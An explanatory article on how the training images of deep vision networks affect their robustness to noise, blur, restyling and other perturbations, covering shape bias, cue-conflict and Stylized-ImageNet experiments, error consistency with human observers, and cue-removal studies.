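# How Training Images Affect Vision Models' Robustness to Altered Pictures

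## Perturbed images, visual cues and how models are compared with people

In computer vision, object recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Since 2012 the best programs for this task have been deep neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following hand-written rules. The images a network learns from are its training diet. By current standards, a small diet is about a million labelled photographs. A large one is a web-scale dataset, which contains hundreds of millions or billions of pictures that software has collected from the web with little human selection. Some diets also include computer-generated images.

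Networks and people now score about equally well on ordinary photographs, but their scores differ on altered ones. An image perturbation is a change that leaves the object's category the same, such as noise, blur, fog, the style of a painting or a broken outline. People can still recognise objects after most changes of this sort, but networks trained on small sets of images often cannot. Training on more images, or more varied ones, might fix this. It is harder to test whether the improved network would recognise objects as people do or would just make fewer mistakes, because that requires measuring how a network reaches its answers as well as how many it gets right.

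### How a network learns to classify images

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) explain that a deep network is a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights, which are set during training. The network turns a photograph's pixels into one score for each category. The training program compares those scores with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the correct category's score. After millions of these corrections, the weights stay fixed, and researchers test the network on photographs it was not trained on. They can also resume training on a smaller, chosen set of images, which is known as fine-tuning.

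The usual small training set is ImageNet. Most experiments use the version from a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes as having 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers queried image search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the right object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. Many of the classes are much more specific than everyday words (120 are dog breeds).

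AlexNet, which won the competition in 2012, left the right class out of its five best guesses on 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. By 2023 the best networks had that figure below 1%. The test is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another. Its images also come from the same sources as the training set, so a network can score well by exploiting quirks that the two sets share. Researchers therefore turned to out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are of a kind absent from the training data. Whether an image is OOD depends on the network, so a greyscale photograph may be OOD for one network and familiar to another trained on images from the web.

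One of the two network designs that recur in these experiments is the convolutional network, which slides small windows of weights across the picture. Each window responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, in the same way wherever it occurs. The next layer slides its own windows over the resulting map of responses, so each layer draws on a wider region of the picture than the one before it. Even before training, this design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is the standard choice.

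A vision transformer starts with far fewer assumptions. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Self-attention then updates each patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches, giving more weight to those with more relevant contents. This allows opposite corners of the picture to affect each other in the first layer. The position codes initially hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from its training images which patches are neighbours.

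Transformers need more training images than convolutional networks to perform well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when they trained only on ImageNet, without strong measures against overfitting, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, the transformers were more accurate. In a more controlled comparison, they trained on random subsets of JFT, Google's private collection of 303 million images. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar computing cost on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. The effect of a larger training set therefore depends partly on the network, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot show which one caused the difference.

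"More data" can mean more different images, more showings of each image, or more kinds of images. The transformers trained on ImageNet went through its 1.28 million pictures 300 times, for about 384 million showings. Some of those trained on JFT went through 303 million pictures seven times, for about 2.1 billion showings. The JFT training used more than 230 times as many different images but only five and a half times as many showings. It also covered 18,000 classes instead of 1,000. Web-scale datasets differ from ImageNet even more in content, since the web is full of drawings, paintings, logos and product shots that ImageNet mostly lacks. Random subsets of one collection, like those from JFT, change the number of images but keep the same mix of kinds. In most comparisons between a model trained on ImageNet and one trained on the web, the number of images, the number of showings and the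 mix of kinds all differ.

### What a picture of a cat contains

A photograph of a cat offers several cues to what it is, and a network may rely on any of them.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. Fur is a texture because one patch looks much like the next. Under this definition, even a picture full of bottles side by side is a texture, though a single bottle is an object with a shape.

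Local shape consists of short edges and small contours, such as the point at the tip of an ear or the curve of a claw. Parts are larger and have names, such as an ear, a paw or the tail. Global shape is the arrangement of the whole animal, with two ears on top of the head, the head at one end of the body, the tail at the other and four legs underneath. A cat with its tail growing from its forehead would keep its texture, local shape and all its parts, but lose its global shape.

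Each common perturbation damages some of these cues more than others, and this is what makes perturbations useful as probes.

| Change to the picture | What the cat loses | What the cat keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fur, whiskers, sharp edges | The coarse arrangement of head, body and tail |
| Noise (random changes to pixels) | Fine texture first, then faint edges | Strong outlines, large areas of light and dark |
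| Silhouette (the cat filled in with black) | Fur, colour and every contour inside the outline | The outline, with any parts that stick out from it |
| Restyling as a painting | Fur, which brushwork replaces, and some small contours | Most of the global shape |
| Shuffled patches | Global shape | Texture, and any local shape or part small enough to fit inside a patch |
| Broken outline | Fur, colour and the continuity of the contours | Short pieces of edge, in their original places |

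How much information a perturbation removes depends on its strength. In a photo of a cat, light blur removes the whiskers, and heavier blur also removes the ears. Whether shuffling patches of the image breaks up a paw depends on the size of the patches. Many experiments therefore apply a perturbation at several strengths and plot how fast accuracy falls.

The best-known collection of this kind is ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five strengths. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. The images are for testing only, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions. To score a model,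 they add up its error rates over the five strengths of a corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, and average the results over the 15 types. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

ResNet-50 scored 76.7, an improvement on AlexNet, but it also makes fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that the corruptions caused, the ResNets showed almost no improvement over AlexNet. A model can do better on corrupted pictures simply because it is more accurate overall, so a claim about robustness needs the clean score next to the corrupted one.

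### Shape bias

Removing a cue from an image also makes the image less like the photographs a network was trained on. A silhouette, for example, has no texture, but it is also a flat black area on white. If a network fails on it, the cause may be the missing texture or a general weakness on unfamiliar images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their silhouette and edge experiments, and created cue-conflict images to avoid it. These images combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Because the two cues indicate different categories, the network's answer shows which one it relied on.

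The 1,280 images, 80 per category, were made with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. The four networks in the main test had already classified every source picture correctly. The human observers were given neutral instructions and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

The score is simple:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model classifies all 1,280 images and gives the shape category 300 times, the texture category 700 times and another category 280 times. Its shape bias is 300 ÷ (300 + 700) = 0.30, which excludes the 280 other answers. A score of 1 would mean that the model never gave the texture category. People come close to that, while standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify by texture rather than shape.

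Because the score drops the third group, a model with 30 shape answers, 70 texture answers and 1,180 others would also score 0.30, although it had recognised almost nothing. This matters in practice because a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images were hard for both people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore plotted the proportion of usable answers beside the bias. Later work often reports the bias alone, which is one reason the score has critics.

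### The laboratory test

Comparing a network with a person requires giving both the same task. ImageNet's own task is unsuitable because it includes 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart and most would call "dog". *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) instead used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, elephant and bear), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, clock, oven, knife and keyboard). Observers choose one of the 16 on every trial, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. For the network, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns assigns the relevant ImageNet classes to the 16 categories, and the category with the highest combined probability counts as its answer. The 2018 study added the probabilities, but a later one averaged them to remove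 the advantage that "dog", with its many breeds, would otherwise have over a category with one or two classes.

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), each trial starts with a small square shown for 300 milliseconds to fix the observer's gaze. The image follows for 200 milliseconds, and then a mask of random noise covers the same area for another 200. The observer has 1,500 milliseconds to click on a category before the next trial begins.

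The short exposure and the mask make the comparison between people and models fairer. Standard networks pass information in one direction only, from pixels to answer, whereas the brain also has many connections running backwards, which let it process an image again. Cutting the image off after 200 milliseconds limits this reprocessing as far as a behavioural experiment can. People could score higher with more time, so a report that a model has exceeded human accuracy on blurred pictures refers to the accuracy of people who saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

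Each experiment has few observers, often between four and ten, and each observer works through hundreds of images in a darkened room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) defend this design against online studies, which have many more participants but no control over the screen, the timing or the observer's attention. Their collection, now the standard one, contains 17 sets of perturbed images and 85,120 trials from 90 observers. Twelve of the sets repeat perturbations from the 2018 study, for which human accuracies already existed. The team measured people again because the earlier study had shown different images to different observers, so its data could be used to compare accuracies but not to find out whether people and models fail on the same pictures.

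### Error consistency

Accuracy measures how many images an observer gets right, but not which ones. Two observers can each get 90 pictures out of 100 right and share none of their ten errors. One might fail on every cat that faces away and the other on every car in shadow, which would strongly suggest that they work in different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, which measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would predict.

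The correction for accuracy matters a good deal. Two observers who are each 95% correct must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never once make the same mistake. The first step is therefore to work out how often two unrelated observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree by chance, either because both are right or because both are wrong:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

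The second step compares that with the agreement that actually occurred:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If a person is right on 90% of images and a model is right on 80%, chance alone would make both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%, for 74% agreement. If they actually agree on 80%, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Out of 100 images, they both fail on five, compared with the two expected by chance. A value of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less than that. The measure ignores what the wrong answers were, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it an oven still count as agreeing.

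Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency in sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and cue-conflict images, even though both groups are about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that networks and people use the same strategy.

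Two observers whose errors overlap no more than expected by chance are probably not doing the same thing, but heavy overlap means only that they may be. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that follow different procedures but always return the same list. Observers that rely on different cues can also fail on the same picture because it is too blurred for any of them to recognize.

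A difference in accuracy also limits error consistency. The person and the model in the example must disagree on at least 10% of images, because one of them is right that much more often. Their agreement therefore cannot exceed 90%, and their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.62. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work often compared people with models of very different accuracy, which partly guaranteed a low value. It also explains that, when accuracies match, a value of 0.4 is what would result if one observer copied 40% of the other's responses and produced the rest independently.

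Klein and colleagues also found that the measure is noisy. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval around a single value is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and models that the 2021 study reported. Many conditions in that study had fewer images. Averaging over conditions helps, and when they reanalysed the data for all 52 of the study's models, they still found that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. The ranking of the models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%.

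*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web-scale data, reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 for models compared with people. A difference as large as that range can be somewhat informative, but a difference of a few hundredths between two models tested on a few hundred images usually isn't.

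## Training on distorted and restyled photographs

If a network fails on noisy pictures because its training diet contained none, the obvious remedy is to add some. Geirhos and colleagues tried this in 2018, after first measuring how far networks lagged behind people. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) and small groups of observers classified pictures under twelve distortions, for a total of 82,880 human trials. The networks did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People had a small advantage on low-contrast pictures and a larger one on noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything. (Accuracy is no longer where the best models fall short: by 2025 they matched or beat people on most distorted pictures, according to *LAION-C*.)

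The team then trained nine networks from scratch: one on ordinary colour photographs, one on greyscale photographs, and seven on photographs with one type of distortion each. All nine were ResNet-50 networks and used the same photographs, about a fifth of ImageNet. The team applied the distortions during training, giving each photograph a strength drawn at random from those in the test.

Every specialist network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, so the network design can cope with badly degraded pictures. On other distortions, the specialists sometimes did slightly better than the network trained on colour photographs and sometimes worse. The most striking failure involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount within a fixed range to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person,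 but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

Training on more than one kind of distortion did not solve the problem. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than networks trained on a single distortion, but they also went through their training images 200 times instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the extra passes, so the mixing may have contributed little. Two other networks trained on every kind of picture except one type of noise. They reached high accuracy on all eight kinds they trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where guessing gives about 6% and a network trained on that noise alone scored above 70%.

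No training set can contain every possible distortion, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distortions to the training data one by one would not produce general robustness. They then examined which cues the networks were using.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Noise destroys texture before large contours, so a network that relies on texture should fail on noisy pictures that people can still recognise by shape. To find out which cue networks use, Geirhos and colleagues built the cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures.

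Iterative style transfer can combine a photograph of a cat with a picture of elephant skin to produce an image of a cat covered in elephant skin. It uses a network already trained to classify photographs. The network's responses to the cat photograph show which patterns appear where. For the elephant skin, the program measures how strongly the responses to different patterns rise and fall together across the whole picture, which captures the texture but not its layout. The program then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's responses to it match the cat's layout and the elephant skin's correlations.

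The team made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of the 1,280 images, shape and texture came from the same category, so these images did not count towards shape bias.

The study comprised 48,560 trials by 97 observers, and 38,400 of the trials used cue-conflict images. When the ten observers with neutral instructions gave either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The shape share was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet among the other three networks.

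People might have chosen shape because they assumed the experimenters wanted it, so two more groups of ten saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like the neutral group, and the group told to ignore shape still gave many shape answers. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of the networks trained on ImageNet.

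### How Stylized-ImageNet makes texture useless

In an ordinary photograph, fur is good evidence for "cat", so a network that can classify by fur may learn little else. Geirhos and colleagues removed that evidence by restyling every photograph in ImageNet. For each one, a program picked one of 79,434 paintings at random and applied its style to the photograph, keeping the original label.

They used a faster form of style transfer called AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation). An encoder network first converts the photograph and the painting into stacks of feature maps. Each map records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the picture. The program then rescales every map of the photograph so that its mean and standard deviation equal those of the painting:

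new map = (photograph's map − photograph's mean) ÷ photograph's standard deviation × painting's standard deviation + painting's mean

A decoder network turns the new maps back into a picture. The high and low points of each map stay where they were, so the cat's outline is largely preserved. The overall strength and contrast of each pattern now come from the painting, and brushwork replaces the fur.

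The program picks a painting regardless of the label, so thick brushstrokes are as likely to cover a cat as a truck. A network that classifies by brushstrokes will be wrong nearly every time, and training will shift its weights towards cues that still predict the label, such as contours. AdaIN also differs from the method used to make the cue-conflict images, so a network could not score well on those images just because it had trained on the same artefacts.

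To check that restyling had removed the texture cue, the team used BagNets, which classify a picture from small patches without using their arrangement. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had the right class among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. A BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide reached 48.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Patches of that size can hold a good deal of local shape, so success on the restyled pictures is weak evidence that a network has learned the global arrangement of an object.

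Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network started with weights from ordinary ImageNet training, so it had trained on photographs first and then on restyled photographs. The effects on accuracy and corruption robustness depended on how the two were mixed. The last four columns of the table show ImageNet-C scores (lower is better).

| Training images | Accuracy on clean photographs | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG compression |
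|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 73.2 |

The network trained only on restyled pictures had the strong shape bias, but its overall ImageNet-C score was no better than the ordinary network's. It did better on noise and worse on blur, brightness and JPEG compression. Its poor accuracy on clean photographs probably explains some of that loss. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, which would teach a network to depend on sharp edges that blur removes. But on the distortions from their 2018 study, the same network beat the ImageNet-trained network on almost everything except blur and came close to human robustness.

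Training on the mixed set of images improved the score on 13 of the 15 corruptions, even though none of the 15 appeared in the set. A final round of training on ordinary photographs brought accuracy on unaltered images slightly above its original level but undid more than half of the gain in robustness.

This worked much better than distortion training, because the benefit carried over to unfamiliar distortions. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that the networks became robust because they relied on a shape-based representation, and that people are robust for the same reason.

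### Does shape bias cause robustness?

Restyling makes texture useless for predicting the label and shows the network a far wider range of appearances. Either change could produce the robustness, so a test of the shape explanation needs training images that make one change without the other.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated whether the bias comes from data augmentation, the random changes that training programs routinely make to photographs. They first showed that the design of convolutional networks does not prevent them from learning shape. When they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters composed of small letters, both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

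ImageNet training usually crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which can remove most of an object's outline while leaving textures such as fur. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Hermann and colleagues then returned to random crops and added changes one at a time: colour distortion, blur, noise, a minimum crop of 64% of the photograph, more frequent augmentation and three times as much training. Shape bias rose at every step and reached 62.2% without using any paintings. ImageNet accuracy ended at 71.1%, and accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

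The shape bias of 62.2% makes the network seem more like human vision than it is, because the figure leaves out images on which the network chose neither the shape nor the texture category. The network gave the shape category on 38.3% of the cue-conflict images, the texture category on 23.3%, and some other answer on the remaining 38.4%. Its training images also included blur and noise, which would explain any extra robustness to those corruptions more simply than a reliance on shape would.

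In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim more directly by using edge maps, which are white outlines on black that an edge-detecting network extracts from photographs. Edge maps contain shape and almost no texture, but they lack the variety of styles in Stylized-ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first with various special images and then with a combination that included ordinary photographs. All the networks scored about 87% on clean pictures, so differences in clean accuracy cannot account for the results below. The shape and texture columns give the number of answers of each kind on 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column gives average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

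| Images added to the photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

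Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. The blended images produced the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures and the fewest shape-based answers of any special training set. Mummadi and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with 200 classes and with larger networks, including ResNet-50, and reached the same conclusion.

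They ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on restyled photographs. The usual shape-bias ratio reverses that order, because the network trained on restyled photographs hardly ever gave a texture answer. Their conclusion holds with either measure. Training on edge maps more than tripled the ratio without improving robustness, and the most robust network had a lower ratio than the one trained on edge maps.

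Mummadi and colleagues think restyling works because it varies the appearance of pictures while keeping them fairly close to natural photographs. Transferring style from other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings, which fits that explanation. Another of their experiments also fits it. They froze all the pattern detectors in a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the detectors' outputs, using pictures with one kind of corruption. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network had evidently already learned patterns useful in blurred pictures but had given them too little weight.

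The edge-map result shows that a strong shape bias is not enough for robustness, but an edge map is a poor substitute for everything that "shape" covers. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, argue that edges may convey little about the shape of a partly hidden object. They instead trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 kinds of augmentation. They tested the networks on the 17 sets of perturbed images from the 2021 comparison with people, divided into a style group (sketches, silhouettes and the like) and a noise group (noise, blur and other degradations).

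As shape bias rose, accuracy on the style group usually rose and accuracy on the noise group fell. The noise result is the opposite of what the shape explanation predicts. The trend comes from a curve fitted through one network per augmentation, so small differences between networks mean little. The style group also includes the cue-conflict images, and if the shape category counts as the right answer for them, part of the rise in accuracy is automatic.

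Some of the most useful augmentations had no obvious connection with shape bias. Darkening the training pictures improved average accuracy on the perturbed sets more than any other change. Sliding each picture sideways raised accuracy on clean pictures from 89.1% to 92.2%, on the noise group from 43.0% to 46.8%, and on the style group from 28.9% to 33.2%. Robustness and clean accuracy could therefore improve together, whereas in Hermann's experiments robustness had come with lower clean accuracy. Golpayegani and colleagues infer that ImageNet's photographs are too uniform in lighting and too often have their objects in the centre. Not all added variety helped, however, as a wavy distortion lowered average accuracy on the perturbed sets by 3.5 points.

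Earlier studies had often compared networks of different designs, and those differences can create a correlation between shape bias and robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) avoided this by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks of identical design, trained in different ways without images from outside ImageNet. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best network on a set of naturally difficult photographs had a shape bias of only 0.17.

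For most types of training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, renditions and restyled photographs, but not with accuracy on corrupted pictures. The results were different for adversarial training, which repeatedly makes tiny changes to each training picture, chosen to cause errors, and trains the network on the results. Networks trained this way were most accurate on renditions, and most resistant to such changes, when their shape bias was around 0.5, meaning they relied about equally on shape and texture. However, these networks had almost identical training settings, so the pattern may not apply more widely.

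A correlation across 48 networks cannot establish or rule out a cause, as Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge. The edge-map experiment is stronger evidence about causation because it changed the training images while holding clean accuracy constant. Both studies are evidence against shape bias as a general cause of robustness to noise and blur. Reliance on shape could still help with drawings and paintings, which lack the textures of ordinary photographs.

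### How people and networks learn to recognise noisy objects

If shape bias does not make networks robust to noise, it may not make people robust either. People may instead become robust through practice, since they see things through rain, snow and poor light throughout their lives. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, gave 20 people and six convolutional networks the same training. The networks had already learned from clean ImageNet photographs.

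Each training picture was a weighted mixture of a greyscale photograph and Gaussian noise, so a weight of 0.4 meant 40% photograph and 60% noise. On each trial, a person watched an object emerge from pure noise and stopped the sequence as soon as they could name its category. After 800 trials, each with a different picture, people could recognise new objects through more noise than before. The networks initially tolerated much less noise than people did. They were then trained on noisy versions of the same 800 pictures, far fewer than ImageNet training uses, and afterwards their thresholds did not differ significantly from those of the trained people.

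In a second experiment, 32 people practised on 400 pictures of either animals or inanimate objects. They improved only on the group they had practised. The networks improved on both groups, though more on the one they were trained on. When Jang and Tong first trained the networks on some moderately noisy pictures of all kinds, enough to match people's initial performance, further training on one group helped only that group, as it had with people.

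Experiments on a 19-layer network suggest why. When training could change only the first four layers, which detect simple patterns, the network improved on nearly all objects. When training could change only the last seven, it improved mostly on the practised group. Jang and Tong infer that adults have already gained the general skill from everyday life. This is plausible, but a few hours of adult learning cannot show how that skill first developed.

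Their results also qualify the conclusion of the 2018 study. Training on Gaussian noise made the networks much more robust to three other kinds of noise, and to pixelation and JPEG compression. One of the three was impulse noise, which is similar to the salt-and-pepper noise that the specialized networks in the 2018 study had failed on. The results may differ partly because these networks had already learned from clean pictures, whereas the earlier ones learned from distorted pictures from the start. Jang and Tong suggest that learning carries over when both kinds of noise mainly affect fine detail. The networks did not improve as much on most other corruptions in ImageNet-C, and their accuracy on blurred pictures barely rose. In Jang and Tong's earlier work, however, training on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures had improved robustness to noise as well as blur.

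A network that matches people's thresholds may still make different mistakes. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compared the errors of people and networks by which categories each confused with which. From these confusions they inferred a penalty for each kind of mistake for a given observer. They then calculated how much information about the true category the observer's answers would have to carry to keep the average penalty below any given level. The slope of the resulting curve is the extra information needed to reduce the average penalty a little further, and the curvature is how unevenly that requirement changes along the curve. People's curves were gentler and smoother than the networks'.

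Standard ImageNet-trained networks had steeper, more curved lines than people, even where their accuracy was similar. ResNet-50 networks that Caglar and colleagues call "distortion-trained", because their whole training set was degraded, came closer to people in both slope and curvature but were less accurate than people. Two other groups of networks were more accurate than people. A companion paper, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), describes one group as trained on a single family of perturbations and the other on mixtures of noise-like corruptions. Both groups had slopes indistinguishable from the human slope, but their lines were less curved. None of these training sets produced both human accuracy and a human pattern of confusions.

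The average accuracy of a single-distortion network needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how many of the test pictures contain the distortion the network was trained on. The curves also depend on several modelling steps, and they summarise confusions between categories, not responses to individual pictures, so they cannot replace error consistency.

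## Testing texture reliance by removing one cue at a time

The claim that ImageNet-trained networks rely on texture comes mainly from cue-conflict images. But shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, and a network that prefers texture might still do well without it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

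### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape. When style transfer combines the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair, it copies some of the chair's colours and contours too, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised pieces of a chair. The texture also fills the background, which gives the texture category an advantage because convolutional networks combine evidence from all over the picture.

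People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette. Burgert and colleagues suspect that the icons made people more likely to choose by shape, especially when they were unsure. They also object that a network can favour one of two conflicting cues because that cue is conspicuous, even if the network could classify images without it. The test also leaves out colour and does not carry over to satellite or medical images.

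### Removing shape, texture or colour

The main experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. To remove global shape, the team cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide and could hold a whole head or wheel. To remove local shape, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels wide. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur but mostly preserves its outline, because the colours on either side of the outline differ. To remove colour, they converted each photograph to greyscale.

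No such change removes its target cue completely or leaves the others untouched. The filter cut two measures of fine detail to about half their original values, and two measures of edge structure to 74% and 86%. Shuffling the 6-by-6 grid cut the edge measures to 21% and 15%.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change. All the networks also trained on ImageNet except CLIP, which learned by matching web images to their captions.

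| Observer | Other training images | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | None | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | None | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 300 million | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | About 14 million | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
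| ViT (transformer) | About 14 million | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (transformer) | None | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 400 million, with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. People also found the 6-by-6 shuffle hardest, but lost only a quarter of their accuracy. CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports that idea with a different test, in which language guidance during training made networks rely less on texture and more on shape in cue-conflict images. But captions are not essential, since DeiT almost matched CLIP after training on ImageNet alone.

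Training on more images did not guarantee a human-like result. EfficientNet had 300 million extra images and did slightly worse than the basic ResNet-50 when local shape was removed. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on pictures 456 pixels wide and tested on pictures 224 pixels wide. Comparing the two ResNet-50 networks better isolates the effect of training methods, because the networks share a design and a set of photographs. Modern training blends photographs together, pastes pieces of one into another, erases patches and goes through the set 600 times instead of 100. These changes more than doubled the accuracy that remained when local shape was removed.

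Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with pasted rectangles. Shuffling creates seams between the pieces, and a network trained on cut-up photographs may tolerate seams better. To measure the seams' effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from shuffled pictures onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXt V2 scored 91% with the seams alone and 35% with shuffling. Breaking up the object therefore lowers scores more than the seams do, but older networks are also much more sensitive to the seams.

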